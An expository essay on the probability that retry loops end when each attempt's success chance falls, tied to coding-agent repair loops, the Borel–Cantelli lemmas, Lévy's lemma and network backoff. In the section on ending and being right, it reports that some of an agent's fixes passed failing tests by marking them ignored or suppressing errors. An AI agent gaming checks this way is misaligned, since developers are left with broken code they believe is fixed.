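# Retry loops whose chance of success falls with each attempt, and when they still end with probability one

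## What it means for a retry loop to end

A retry loop is a program that repeats an attempt until a check reports success. Network software uses retry loops to resend lost messages. Coding agents, which are language models allowed to edit files and run commands, use them to write a patch, run the tests, and try again if the tests fail. Because any attempt may fail by chance, nobody can say beforehand how many attempts a run will need. We can sometimes prove a weaker guarantee, that the loop ends with probability one. This guarantee holds if every attempt has the same positive chance of success. If the chance shrinks from attempt to attempt, whether the guarantee holds depends on how fast it shrinks.

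### One loop in detail

Google runs a loop of this kind on its engineers' code. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowAgent, an agent that starts when a proposed change to the company's code makes an automated test fail. The agent first reads the test logs and the change. A language model (a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) then edits the code, and the tests run again. If they still fail, the model receives the new error output and tries another edit. The loop stops when the tests pass, or if they still haven't passed after 100 tool calls or 30 minutes. A tool call is a single action, such as opening a file or starting a test.

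An *attempt* is one pass through the loop, here one patch and one test run. The *check* determines whether the loop stops or tries again, and here it is the tests. The *context* is the text a language model reads before it answers, including earlier attempts and their error messages if the program keeps them. A *cap* is a fixed maximum number of attempts, after which the loop stops and reports failure. FlowAgent limits tool calls and minutes rather than attempts, but its two limits serve the same purpose as a cap.

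What counts as one attempt is partly a choice. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, studied agents trying to fix real bugs in Python programs. They counted a whole session of up to eight model responses as one attempt and ran the deciding test at the end. The mathematics works whether an attempt is a session or a single response.

### Success chance and survival probability

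The *success chance* p_n is the probability that attempt n succeeds, given that all earlier attempts failed. "Succeeds" means only that the check reports success. The condition about earlier failures matters for agents, because attempt 5 happens only after four failures, and if the program keeps its history the model reads all four before it writes anything. The *survival probability* S_n is the probability that the first n attempts all fail, so that an uncapped loop is still running:

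S_n = (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) ⋯ (1 − p_n)

The formula does not require the attempts to be independent, because each factor is the chance that an attempt fails given that all earlier ones failed. The product of these factors is the chance that every attempt fails. If the first three success chances are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, all three attempts fail with probability 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.50. If the chance had stayed at 0.3, the probability would be about 0.34.

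With a constant 0.3 chance of success, the formula reduces to S_n = 0.7^n. The probability that the loop is still running is 0.17 after 5 attempts, 0.028 after 10, and 0.0008 after 20. After 39 attempts, it is below one in a million.

The value 0.3 is close to a success rate measured in practice. Ye and colleagues took 181 failed repair attempts by a small OpenAI model, gpt-5.4-mini, and retried each one from the original code and prompt. Of these plain retries, 29.8% passed the tests. This rate is an average over bugs of very unequal difficulty, so it does not imply that any particular bug has a 0.3 chance of being fixed on every attempt. The team retried each failure five times in all, four of them with some record of what had gone wrong, and in 63 of the 181 cases all five retries failed.

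The *expected attempts* are the average number of attempts until success. We can find them by adding up survival probabilities. A run always makes its first attempt, makes its second with probability S_1, its third with probability S_2, and so on, so the average is 1 + S_1 + S_2 + ⋯. For the constant chance of 0.3 this is 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + ⋯ = 1/0.3, or about 3.3. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version for language-model agents. If the check is perfect, the attempts are fresh and independent, each goes wrong with probability ε below 1, and there is no cap, then the loop ends with probability one and needs 1/(1 − ε) attempts on average. The result depends heavily on the attempts being fresh and independent, and we can't assume either for an agent that keeps its failures in context.

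The 0.3 loop could fail forever, since each attempt fails with probability 0.7 however many have failed before it, but the probability of such an endless run is zero. An endless run must begin with 10 failures, which happens with probability 0.028, and then continue to 39, which happens less than once in a million runs. Its probability can be no larger than any S_n, and the S_n eventually drop below every positive number, so it must be zero. *Almost-sure termination* means that the loop ends with probability one, so S_n tends to zero. The word "almost" is used because an endless run is still possible, even though it has probability zero.

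### Four things "it terminates" can mean

An engineer who says that a loop terminates may mean that every possible run ends, or only that the loop ends with probability one. A loop that tries each of the 1,000 codes of a three-digit lock once terminates in the first sense, because if 999 codes have failed, the last one must open the lock. The 0.3 loop terminates only in the second sense, because it has a possible run in which every attempt fails and the loop never ends.

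A loop that ends with probability one can still have an infinite expected number of attempts. If p_n = 1/(n + 1), the success chances are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Then S_n = 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × ⋯ × n/(n + 1), which cancels to 1/(n + 1). This tends to zero, so the loop ends with probability one. But the expected number of attempts is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ⋯, which grows without limit. If every run is cut off at 1,000 attempts, the average length is about 7.5, and if the cutoff is a million, it is about 14.4. The average keeps rising as the cutoff is raised because rare, very long runs add to it.

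Benjamin Kaminski's thesis chapter *Probabilistic Termination* distinguishes the same notions with short programs. One program starts a counter at 10 and, on each coin toss, either lowers it by one or leaves it unchanged. It reaches zero after 20 tosses on average. Another program either lowers or raises the counter by one on each toss. It also reaches zero with probability one, but the expected number of tosses is infinite.

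Finally, the engineer may mean that the loop ends within a stated cap. This is the easiest of the claims to prove. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) proves it in a few lines for one agent. A counter goes up by one each round, and an unconditional rule stops the loop when the counter reaches the limit, whatever text the model produces. The proof doesn't depend on the chance of success, but a capped loop can end without succeeding. With a constant chance of 0.3 and a cap of 10, this happens in 2.8% of runs. It happens far more often with FlowAgent, which found a fix for 421,818 of the 781,874 changes it worked on, about 54%. Ziftci and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to the limits on its running time and tool calls.

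A cap also has to apply to the part of the program that repeats. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched 6,549 agent projects for loops without an effective bound and confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. The common frameworks for building agents supply caps such as max_iterations and max_turns, but developers can leave them out, set them badly or attach them to code that does not repeat. In one case the loop continued for as long as the model kept calling tools such as a web search. The code contained a break command, but it exited only an inner loop, and the outer loop kept running. In a program like this, only the model's output determines when the loop stops, so any guarantee that it ends has to come from the chances of success on each attempt.

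### Ending and being right

A loop ends when its check passes, which can happen even when the attempt has failed. Some of FlowAgent's fixes made a failing test pass by marking it to be ignored. Another put the test's comparison inside code that suppressed the error. Three experienced developers reviewed the fixes for 195 failures and judged 131 (67%) correct.

Zhao and colleagues work out how a faulty check affects a loop of independent attempts. If each attempt has probability a of being right and accepted, and probability b of being wrong but accepted, the loop needs 1/(a + b) attempts on average, and the accepted answer is wrong with probability b/(a + b). For example, if a model writes a correct patch with probability 0.3, and the check accepts every correct patch and one in ten wrong ones, then a = 0.3 and b = 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. The chance that the check accepts an attempt rises from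 0.3 to 0.37, so the loop ends after 2.7 attempts on average instead of 3.3, but 19% of the patches it delivers are wrong. A check that accepts more wrong patches therefore makes the loop finish sooner. If the model cannot fix the bug at all, then a = 0 and b = 0.1, and the loop still ends with probability one, after ten attempts on average, but always with a wrong patch.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied loops that draw new programs from a model until one passes a set of tests. Drawing again does not lower the chance that a wrong program passes, so accuracy has an upper limit that more attempts cannot raise. The limit was lower for weaker models, whose accepted programs more often failed a larger set of hidden tests.

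Checks of this quality are not rare. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used test of coding agents, have serious flaws. Some of these tasks have tests that cover too little and pass incomplete fixes, while others have tests that reject correct work because they require details the task description never mentioned. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports a fluid-dynamics task whose check gave full marks to a 134-line program without a grid, the mesh of points on which a simulation normally computes the flow. The program evaluated exact solutions that it could take from the task's specification. Of the 28 defects found in that project's checks, however, only 2 made them accept wrong work, while 24 made them reject correct work.

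Wrongful rejection lowers p_n, so it can keep a loop from ending. A check that rejects every patch, correct or not, makes p_n zero, and the loop runs forever even if the model solved the problem on its first attempt. When each attempt revises the previous one, a correct patch that the check rejects may also be spoiled in the next round. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which revising an already valid answer spoiled it with a probability close to 0.94.

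### Why the success chance may fall

In the 0.3 loop, the hundredth attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. An agent's hundredth attempt usually starts from a different position than its first, and there are at least three reasons to expect that position to be worse.

Each failure can add a patch and a page of error output to the context the model must read, and models tend to be less accurate when that context is longer. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), a comparison of 26 models answering questions about documents, median accuracy fell by 10.4 percentage points when the context went from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

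The added text is also full of mistakes. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, found that wrong drafts in the context make similar errors more likely in new answers, and *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that a model's own past errors hurt its performance beyond the effect of context length. This may not happen in every retry loop, since an error message can also help. In the experiment by Ye and colleagues, retries that included a transcript of the failed attempt passed 39.2% of the time, compared with 29.8% for plain retries. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives little sign that the transcripts hurt.

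Providers also set rate limits on requests or tokens per minute, and an agent that exceeds one receives an error instead of an answer. According to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors*, even failed requests count towards the per-minute limits, so a program that keeps resending can stay blocked for longer. Long prompts use up the token allowance faster, so a growing context can also make these errors more likely. Some errors never clear by themselves. If the account has run out of prepaid credit, the chance of success is zero until somebody pays.

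A retry loop can still end with probability one when its chance of success falls with each attempt. If the chance starts at 0.3 and never falls below 0.05, then S_n is at most 0.95^n, which tends to zero, and the expected number of attempts is at most 20. A loop can fail to end with probability one only if its chance of success falls towards zero, and even then some loops do end with probability one, such as the loop with p_n = 1/(n + 1). If no single attempt is certain to succeed, the loop ends with probability one exactly when the sum p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + ⋯ grows without limit.

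## The divergent-sum condition, 1909 to 1937

The French mathematician Émile Borel published this condition in 1909. He considered an endless series of trials in which trial n succeeds with probability p_n however the other trials turn out, and asked how likely the series is to contain no successes, any given number of them, or infinitely many. Barone and Novikoff (1978) go through his answers in *A History of the Axiomatic Formulation of Probability from Borel to Kolmogorov*. Assuming that no trial is certain to succeed, Borel found that the probability that all the trials fail is the infinite product (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)(1 − p_3)⋯, which is zero exactly when p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + ⋯ grows without limit. Mathematicians call such a sum *divergent*, and a sum that stays below some finite number *convergent*.

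A retry loop that never ends is a series of trials without a success, so Borel's result already covers loops whose attempts are independent, but an agent's attempts are not independent if it reads its own failures. Much of the work between 1909 and 1937 was about what can replace independence.

### The two Borel–Cantelli lemmas

Borel's best-known result is that the probability of infinitely many successes is 0 if the sum of the success probabilities converges and 1 if it diverges. Textbooks now split this result into two lemmas, named after Borel and the Italian mathematician Francesco Paolo Cantelli.

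The lemma for convergent sums holds for any events, independent or not. If their probabilities have a convergent sum, then with probability one only finitely many of them happen. The proof needs only Boole's inequality, by which the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. If infinitely many events happen, then at least one happens after the Nth, however large N is. The chance of that is at most p_(N+1) + p_(N+2) + ⋯, which shrinks to zero as N grows because the full sum converges. With p_n = 1/n², for example, the chance of any success after trial 100 is below 1/100, and after trial 1,000,000 it is below one in a million.

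The lemma for divergent sums requires independence. If independent events have probabilities with a divergent sum, then with probability one infinitely many of them happen. Trials N + 1 to M all fail with probability (1 − p_(N+1))⋯(1 − p_M). Since 1 − x is at most e^(−x) for every x, this product is at most e raised to the power −(p_(N+1) + ⋯ + p_M). As M grows, the sum grows without limit and the bound falls to zero, so with probability one there is at least one success after trial N. This holds for every N, so with probability one there are infinitely many successes.

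Borel assumed independence for both halves. Cantelli, then an actuary, dropped the assumption from the convergent half in 1917. According to Regazzini (2005), in *Probability and statistics in Italy during the First World War*, he did this by extending Boole's inequality from finitely many events to infinitely many. Cantelli also used the inequality in insurance to find a lower bound on the chance that a company's losses stay within its capital in all n periods. Barone and Novikoff show that Borel had come very close to the same lemma in 1903, in a theorem about the volumes of overlapping regions of space, but did not apply it to probability.

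Borel's proofs had other gaps. Barone and Novikoff quote the mathematician Mark Kac's verdict on the 1909 paper: "all of its theorems are true but almost all of the proofs are false". In one gap that bears directly on retry loops, Borel took the limit of the survival probabilities S_n to be the probability of an endless run, without giving a reason. The step follows from countable additivity and doesn't depend on independence. Countable additivity, now a standard axiom, is the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive events add up. By this rule, the probabilities that a run ends at attempt 1, 2, 3 and so on add up to 1 minus the limit of S_n, so the probability that it never ends is the limit itself. For example, if S_n tends to 0.3, then 30% of runs never end.

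### The proof for a retry loop

Both lemmas describe trials that continue after a success, but a retry loop stops at its first success. For a loop in which every success chance p_n is below 1, S_n tends to zero if and only if the sum p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + ⋯ diverges.

Suppose first that the sum diverges. Replacing each factor 1 − p_k by the larger number e^(−p_k) gives

S_n ≤ e^(−(p_1 + p_2 + ⋯ + p_n))

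and the right-hand side tends to zero. The inequality is also useful for a loop with a cap. Once the success chances have added up to 3, at most 5% of runs are still going, and once they have added up to 4.7, fewer than 1% are.

Now suppose that the sum converges. Then there is some attempt N after which all the remaining chances together add up to less than 1/2. Multiplying two factors gives (1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − a − b + ab, which is at least 1 − a − b. Each further factor 1 − c lowers the product by at most c, because the product is never above 1. A run that has failed N times therefore fails at every later attempt up to n with probability at least

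1 − (p_(N+1) + ⋯ + p_n) > 1/2

and so S_n is more than half of S_N, however large n becomes. Since S_N is a product of N positive numbers, it is positive, and S_n can't tend to zero.

This half of the proof fails if some attempt is certain to succeed. A program that tries the 1,000 codes of a three-digit lock in random order has success chances 1/1000, 1/999 and so on up to 1/2 and 1. These chances add up to about 7.5, but the loop always ends.

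The proof does not require independent attempts, because each p_n is conditional on the earlier failures. A loop reaches attempt n only if the check has rejected every earlier attempt, so only one history is possible. Dependence is harder to handle in Borel's endless series, because the trials before trial n can turn out in 2^(n−1) ways, and each may imply a different chance of success on trial n.

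Statisticians who study how long machines last use the same quantities under other names. Kemp, in *Classes of discrete lifetime distributions*, calls them the survivor function and the hazard function. The paper also distinguishes the cumulative hazard, which is −ln S_n apart from a shift in the numbering, from the accumulated hazard, which is the sum of the hazards. The cumulative hazard is always at least as large as the accumulated hazard. We have just proved that, when every hazard is below 1, either both grow without limit or both stay finite.

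### Four falling sequences

The table applies the condition to four loops whose success chances all fall towards zero.

| p_n | First three chances | Sum of all chances | S_10 | S_1000 | Runs that never end | Expected attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(n + 1) | 0.50, 0.33, 0.25 | infinite | 0.091 | 0.001 | none | infinite |
| 2/(n + 2) | 0.67, 0.50, 0.40 | infinite | 0.015 | 0.000002 | none | 2 |
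| 1/(n + 1)² | 0.25, 0.11, 0.06 | 0.645 | 0.545 | 0.5005 | 50% | infinite |
| 2^(−n) | 0.50, 0.25, 0.13 | 1 | 0.289 | 0.289 | 28.9% | infinite |

"None" means "with probability zero." In the earlier example, p_n and S_n both equal 1/(n + 1), and the average number of attempts is infinite.

For p_n = 2/(n + 2), the chance of failure at attempt n is n/(n + 2), so S_n = 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5 × ⋯ × n/(n + 2), which cancels to 2/((n + 1)(n + 2)). The expected number of attempts is 1 + S_1 + S_2 + ⋯. Each S_n equals 2/(n + 1) − 2/(n + 2), so when the terms are added from n = 1, all but the initial 2/2 = 1 cancels. The loop therefore needs 2 attempts on average, though one run in 66 is still going after ten.

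With p_n = 1/(n + 1)², attempt n fails with probability n(n + 2)/(n + 1)², so the first n attempts all fail with probability (n + 2)/(2(n + 1)). This tends to 1/2, so half of all runs never end. A run that does end takes more than n attempts with probability 1/(n + 1), as in the loop with p_n = 1/(n + 1), so even the runs that end have an infinite average length.

The factors of the product for 2^(−n), 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × ⋯, do not cancel, but the proof above gives a good estimate of its limit. After two attempts S_2 = 3/8, and the remaining chances add up to 1/4, so S_n never falls below 3/8 × 3/4, or about 0.281. The limit is about 0.289. The runs that end take 1.5 attempts on average. Of the runs that fail five times, 97% never end.

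The loops with chances 1/(n + 1) and 2^(−n) both start at 0.5, and after three attempts 25% of runs survive in the first and 33% in the second. These early figures alone don't show that only the first loop ends with probability one. The first thousand chances always have a finite sum, so unless one of them is 1, whether a loop ends with probability one depends entirely on the later chances. A proof that it does therefore needs a reason to believe that the chances keep following a pattern beyond the observed attempts.

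### Chances close to c/n

The sequences 1/(n + 1) and 2/(n + 2) belong to a larger family in which p_n is close to c/n for some positive constant c. "Close" here means that the differences between p_n and c/n, taken without their signs, have a convergent sum. To see how S_n behaves, take logarithms and use the series −ln(1 − x) = x + x²/2 + x³/3 + ⋯:

−ln S_n = (p_1 + ⋯ + p_n) + (p_1² + ⋯ + p_n²)/2 + ⋯

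The sum of the chances is roughly c(1 + 1/2 + ⋯ + 1/n), which differs from c ln n by an amount that approaches a constant. The squares of the chances behave like c²/n², so their sum converges, and the higher powers are smaller still. Therefore −ln S_n equals c ln n plus a term that approaches a constant, and S_n is close to K n^(−c), where the constant K depends on the early attempts.

The loop ends with probability one for every positive c, but the expected number of attempts is finite only if c exceeds 1. That number is 1 + S_1 + S_2 + ⋯, and a sum of terms like n^(−c) is finite only for such c. At c = 1 the expected number is infinite, as it is when the chance of success on attempt n is 1/(n + 1).

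The constant c greatly affects how long the loop is likely to run. With p_n = 2/(n + 2), where c = 2, fewer than 1% of runs are still going after 13 attempts. Reaching that level takes about 100 attempts with p_n = 1/(n + 1), where c = 1, and about 3,200 with p_n = 1/(2n), where c = 1/2. The program from Kaminski's chapter that raises or lowers a counter on each coin toss also has a survival probability that falls like n^(−1/2), which is why its expected running time is infinite.

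Some divergent sums grow more slowly than any of these. If p_n = 1/((n + 1) ln(n + 1)), the sum of the first n chances grows like ln(ln n), and S_n falls only like 1/ln n. Halving the number of surviving runs requires squaring the number of attempts, for instance from a thousand to a million. The loop still ends with probability one, but this guarantee has little practical use.

### Adding up the wrong probabilities

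The condition gives the right answer only if each attempt's chance of success is conditional on all earlier attempts having failed. Suppose a program reads an access key when it starts, and the key is valid with probability 1/2. If it is valid, every attempt succeeds, and if not, every attempt fails. Before the run starts, every attempt has a 1/2 chance of success. These unconditional chances have a divergent sum, but half of all runs never end. The lemma for divergent sums doesn't apply because the attempts aren't independent, since the key's validity decides them all. Once attempt 1 has failed, the key must be invalid, so the conditional chances are 1/2, 0, 0 and so on. They add up to 1/2, and S_n stays at 1/2.

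The success chance at attempt n is a share of the runs that reach that attempt. Suppose 50% of all runs finish at the first attempt, 25% at the second and 12.5% at the third, with the share halving each time. Half of all runs reach the second attempt, and half of those succeed there. The success chance is 1/2 at every attempt, so the loop ends with probability one, after 2 attempts on average. Anyone who took the shares of all runs for success chances of 2^(−n) would make the opposite mistake and conclude that 29% of runs go on forever. Shares of all runs can never add up to more than 1, so their sum converges for every loop, including those that are sure to end.

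Chung and Erdős, in *On the Application of the Borel-Cantelli Lemma*, credit Borel with noticing that the divergent half of the lemma holds without independence if each chance in the sum is conditional on the failure of every earlier trial. They found this condition too strict for many purposes and proved a weaker one, which they applied to the times at which a random walk returns to its starting point. For a retry loop, Borel's condition is necessary and sufficient for ending with probability one, since the conditional chances are the p_n in the proof above. However, it guarantees only one success. For example, suppose a fair coin is tossed repeatedly and event n is "the first head comes on toss n". Each event has probability 1/2 given that no earlier event has happened, so the sum diverges, but exactly one event happens. To guarantee infinitely many successes, the sum of the conditional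 chances must also diverge after earlier successes.

### Bounds that hold after every history

Borel's theorem assumed that events were independent, but he applied it to events that were not. He used it to show that the digits 0 and 1 are equally frequent in the long run in the binary expansion of almost every number, and E. Seneta points out the dependence between the events in this argument in a *Mathematical Reviews* review of *Les jeux de l'infini et du hasard* (2019). The same problem arose with continued fractions, where it led to a dispute that produced a better theorem.

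A continued fraction represents a number between 0 and 1 as 1/(a_1 + 1/(a_2 + 1/(a_3 + ⋯))), where each a_n is a positive whole number. For the fractional part of π, the sequence begins 7, 15, 1, 292. Borel claimed that, for a number picked at random, a_n exceeds a given bound φ(n) infinitely often with probability one when the sum of 1/φ(n) diverges, and only finitely often when the sum converges. But the terms depend on one another, and in 1911 the German mathematician Felix Bernstein attacked the proof for ignoring this. Henri Lebesgue had made the same objection in a private letter to Borel, who had forgotten it.

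Bernstein fixed this by calculating the chance that a_n is at least k given all the terms before it. This chance depends on the earlier terms but always lies between 1/k and 2/(k + 1), and such bounds can be multiplied as if the trials were independent. In 1912 Borel turned the idea into a general theorem. If the chance of success at trial n is at least b_n after every possible history, and the b_n have a divergent sum, then infinitely many trials succeed with probability one. If the chance is at most b_n after every history, and the b_n have a convergent sum, then with probability one only finitely many do.

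We can turn this into a retry loop that reads the terms of a random number's continued fraction and stops as soon as a_n is at least n + 1. Bernstein's bounds put its success chance at attempt n between 1/(n + 1) and 2/(n + 2), two of the sequences in the table. So S_n is between 2/((n + 1)(n + 2)) and 1/(n + 1), and the loop ends with probability one even though its attempts are dependent. The bounds don't determine whether the expected number of attempts is finite, since it is 2 at one extreme and infinite at the other.

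Borel gave no proof of the divergent half of his 1912 theorem, and historians disagree about it. Mazliak (2009), in *How Paul Lévy saw Jean Ville and Martingales*, calls it false without independence. As the access key shows, that would be right if Borel's lower bounds b_n were on unconditional chances, but the theorem is correct because they hold whatever happened in earlier trials. Barone and Novikoff supply the missing argument by showing that trials N + 1 to M all fail with probability at most (1 − b_(N+1))⋯(1 − b_M), which tends to zero as M grows when the b_n have a divergent sum.

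### Lévy's version for random contexts

A lower bound that holds after every history is a strong requirement. In many loops, a failure can leave the next attempt in a good or bad position, so the success chance is itself random. The French probabilist Paul Lévy found the version of the lemma that covers this case. Mazliak traces it to a 1929 paper on continued fractions, in which Lévy asserted without proof that an event's frequency stays close to the average of its chances, even when each chance is calculated given the results so far. Proofs followed in the mid-1930s, and Lévy's 1937 book, *Théorie de l'addition des variables aléatoires*, contains the general lemma.

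Let q_n be the probability of event n given everything that happened before it. Since q_n depends on a random past, the sum q_1 + q_2 + ⋯ may diverge in some runs and converge in others. By Lévy's lemma, with probability one, infinitely many of the events happen if the sum diverges and only finitely many if it converges.

The proof tracks a score that rises by 1 − q_n when event n happens and falls by q_n when it doesn't. Given the past, the average change is q_n(1 − q_n) − (1 − q_n)q_n = 0, so the score behaves like a gambler's winnings in a fair game, which mathematicians call a martingale. The Lean community's *Generalized Borel-Cantelli lemma*, a computer-checked version of the proof, uses the fact that if no single change in a martingale is larger than 1, then, except with probability zero, it converges to a limit whenever it stays below some ceiling. If only finitely many events happened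 while the q_n had a divergent sum, the score would stay below a ceiling but fall toward minus infinity. Such runs therefore have probability zero. The same argument with the signs reversed rules out infinitely many events with a convergent sum.

In a retry loop, q_n is the chance that attempt n succeeds given the context it starts from, and p_n is the average of q_n over all runs that reach attempt n. An endless run contains no success, so by Lévy's lemma the sum of its q_n converges, except with probability zero. If the sum of the q_n diverges for every possible sequence of failures, the loop therefore ends with probability one.

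In one example, a loop's first attempt succeeds with probability 1/2. A failure permanently leaves the loop in one of two contexts, with equal probability. In the hopeless context every later attempt fails, while in the good one each attempt still succeeds with probability 1/2. A run never ends if the first attempt fails and leaves the hopeless context, which happens with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Lévy's lemma gives the same division between the contexts, because the chances of success in the hopeless one are 1/2, 0, 0 and so on, with sum 1/2, while in the good one their sum diverges.

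The success chance p_n is taken over the runs that reach attempt n. Half of the runs that reach the second attempt are in each context, so p_2 is the average of 0 and 1/2, which is 1/4. After that, the runs with no chance of success make up a growing share, because only the others can finish. By the fifth attempt, eight in nine of the surviving runs are hopeless, and the success chance is 1/9 × 1/2 = 1/18. The sequence 1/2, 1/4, 1/6, 1/10, 1/18, … roughly halves each time and adds up to about 1.13, so the condition on p_n also shows that some runs never end. Using the average of 1/4 for every later attempt would make the sum diverge and wrongly imply that the loop ends with probability one.

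If every failure in the example's good context carries a 1/2 risk of making the context hopeless, the share of endless runs rises from a quarter to a third. If the bad context lowers the chance of success to 1/(n + 1) rather than to zero, the q_n have a divergent sum in both contexts, so the loop ends with probability one. The expected number of attempts is still infinite, because the quarter of runs that enter the bad context have infinite average length.

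Freedman (1973), in *Another Note on the Borel-Cantelli Lemma and the Strong Law*, made Lévy's lemma quantitative by proving that the number of events stays close to the sum of their conditional chances, and that the probability of a large gap is exponentially small. A simple bound of this kind holds for any retry loop, whatever its contexts. The probability that a run's chances q_n add up to a or more without a success is at most e^(−a), which is 0.7% for a = 5. Freedman also showed that if all the conditional chances are small and their sum is nearly the same number a in every run, the number of events is close to a Poisson distribution with mean a, so the probability that none happens is close to e^(−a). A loop with many small chances that add up to 1 would therefore run forever about 37% of the time. A loop with chances 2^(−n), which also add up to 1, runs forever only 29% of the time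 because its first few chances are large.

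## Retries on a shared channel, from ALOHA to API rate limits

When many senders share a channel, one failed attempt can lower everyone's chance of success, because the sender has to try again and may block the others. Engineers at the University of Hawaii met this problem in the early 1970s with ALOHA, a radio network that connected a central computer to terminals on remote islands. Chlebus (2018), in *Randomized Communication in Radio Networks*, explains that most of its stations were idle most of the time, so the designers let stations send messages at any time instead of reserving regular time slots for each one. If two messages overlapped, the receiver could read neither, and both stations tried again after random delays.

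### Why ALOHA jams

Slotted ALOHA, a version that is easier to analyse, divides time into slots that each fit one message. In every slot, each station with a waiting message sends it with probability q. If exactly one station sends, its message gets through. If two or more send, the messages collide and all of them keep waiting.

With N messages waiting, a particular one goes out alone with probability q(1 − q)^(N−1), because its station must send and the other N − 1 must stay silent. Any of the N messages could be the one that gets through, so the slot delivers a message with probability

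N q (1 − q)^(N−1)

For q = 0.1, the probability of success is about 0.39 when N = 10 messages are waiting, 0.029 when N = 50, and 0.0003 when N = 100. *The Instability of all Backoff Protocols* (Goldberg, 2026) points out that the best choice of q is 1/N. This choice keeps the probability near 1/e, or 0.37, however large N is, but the stations don't have the value of N.

Suppose q = 0.1 and one new message arrives every ten slots on average. While 2 to 34 messages are waiting, each slot succeeds with probability above 0.1, so messages leave faster than they arrive. With 35 or more waiting, messages arrive faster than they leave, and the backlog tends to grow. Suppose it reaches 100. If nothing gets through, the backlog stays at 100 for about ten slots, then at 101 for about ten more, and so on, and each extra message lowers the chance of success by about 9%. The chances in all these slots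 add up to only about 0.03, so there is about a 97% chance that no message ever gets through again.

A channel with a small backlog can also jam permanently. In every slot there is a tiny but fixed chance that 100 or more new messages arrive at once. With probability one such bursts keep happening, and each has a chance of about 97% or more of jamming the channel for good. Permanent jamming therefore happens with probability one, just as a retry loop eventually succeeds if its chance of success never falls below some positive number. Ross (2009), in *A Simple Proof of Instability of a Random-Access Communication Channel*, proved that only finitely many messages get through under ALOHA, even if stations change their sending probability after collisions, as long as it stays above some positive number.

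The channel can take a very long time to jam. By a rough estimate, an empty channel in this example needs more than a trillion slots to build up a backlog of 35 messages. With 0.3 arrivals per slot, messages start to arrive faster than the channel clears them once the backlog reaches 19, which takes only a few thousand slots.

*Development of the ALOHANET* (Abramson, 1985) describes how theory and the design of the experimental network influenced each other. Abramson's early heuristic argument, reconstructed in Massoulié's *Random access protocols for channel access*, treated the number of sending attempts per slot as a Poisson variable with a steady mean G. A slot then succeeds with probability G e^(−G), which can be as high as 1/e, so the channel should cope with any arrival rate below 0.37. This analysis was too optimistic, which may be partly because G rises with the backlog instead of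 staying steady.

### How much stations must back off

The obvious remedy is *backoff*, in which a station sends less often after each collision. In 1985 Frank Kelly proposed the model still used to compare backoff rules. New messages arrive at random, on average λ per slot, each at its own station, and a station learns only whether its own messages have collided. In *The Number of Packets Transmitted by Collision Detect Random Access Schemes* (1987), Kelly and MacPhee proved that every backoff rule in this model has a critical arrival rate. With probability one, infinitely many messages get through if λ is below that rate, and only finitely many do if λ is above it.

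Their criterion is again a sum of success chances. Let μ_t be the average number of times that a station sends a message in its first t slots if every attempt collides. Now suppose that the channel has been jammed from the start, and consider slot t. Messages that arrived s slots ago contribute λ times the probability that a station sends at that age. Adding this up over all ages gives an average of λμ_t sends in the slot. The actual number has a Poisson distribution, so exactly one station sends with probability

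λμ_t e^(−λμ_t)

If the sum of these probabilities converges, then by the first Borel–Cantelli lemma a jammed channel has only finitely many slots with a single sender. This calculation leaves out the messages that get through, but Kelly and MacPhee proved that the conclusion also holds for the real channel, and that infinitely many messages get through if the sum diverges.

The table applies the criterion to three rules.

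| Chance of sending after k collisions | Sends in the first t slots, μ_t | Chance of a single sender in slot t | Messages that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| q (ALOHA) | qt | λqt e^(−λqt) | finitely many |
| 1/k² | about (3t)^(1/3) | falls like e^(−λ(3t)^(1/3)) | finitely many |
| 2^(−k) | about log₂ t | about λ log₂ t × t^(−λ/ln 2) | infinitely many if λ < 0.69 |

The 1/k² rule is a form of polynomial backoff. A station waits about k² slots after its k-th collision, so k collisions take about k³/3 slots. After a million slots it has sent about 144 times, compared with 100,000 times under ALOHA with q = 0.1. This is still too often, because the chance that exactly one station sends falls faster than any power of t, though more slowly than in ALOHA, so the sum of these chances converges however small λ is. Replacing the square with a higher power does not help. According to *Notes on Contention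 Resolution*, rules that depend on a message's age have a critical arrival rate of zero exactly when the number of sends grows faster than log t.

### Binary exponential backoff

The last rule in the table, *binary exponential backoff*, halves the chance of sending after every collision. Ethernet, the standard technology for local networks, uses a version of it. The number of sends grows like the logarithm of t, so the chance that exactly one sender transmits falls only like a power of t, apart from a logarithmic factor. If λ is below ln 2 (about 0.69), that power is less than 1 and the sum diverges.

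With λ = 0.3, for example, a jammed channel has about six senders per slot after a million slots, and the probability that exactly one sends is 0.015. After a billion slots, that probability is about 0.001. The sum of these probabilities over all slots diverges, so another success always follows. But after a million slots, about 20 new messages arrive for each one that gets through.

The retry loop for a single message makes only about one attempt each time the message's age doubles, while the channel keeps getting busier. On the same estimate, the k-th attempt succeeds with probability at most about e^(−0.3k), and these probabilities have a finite sum. A message that arrives after a million slots has only about a 6% chance of ever getting through. The channel as a whole still delivers infinitely many messages, but most of the individual retry loops never end.

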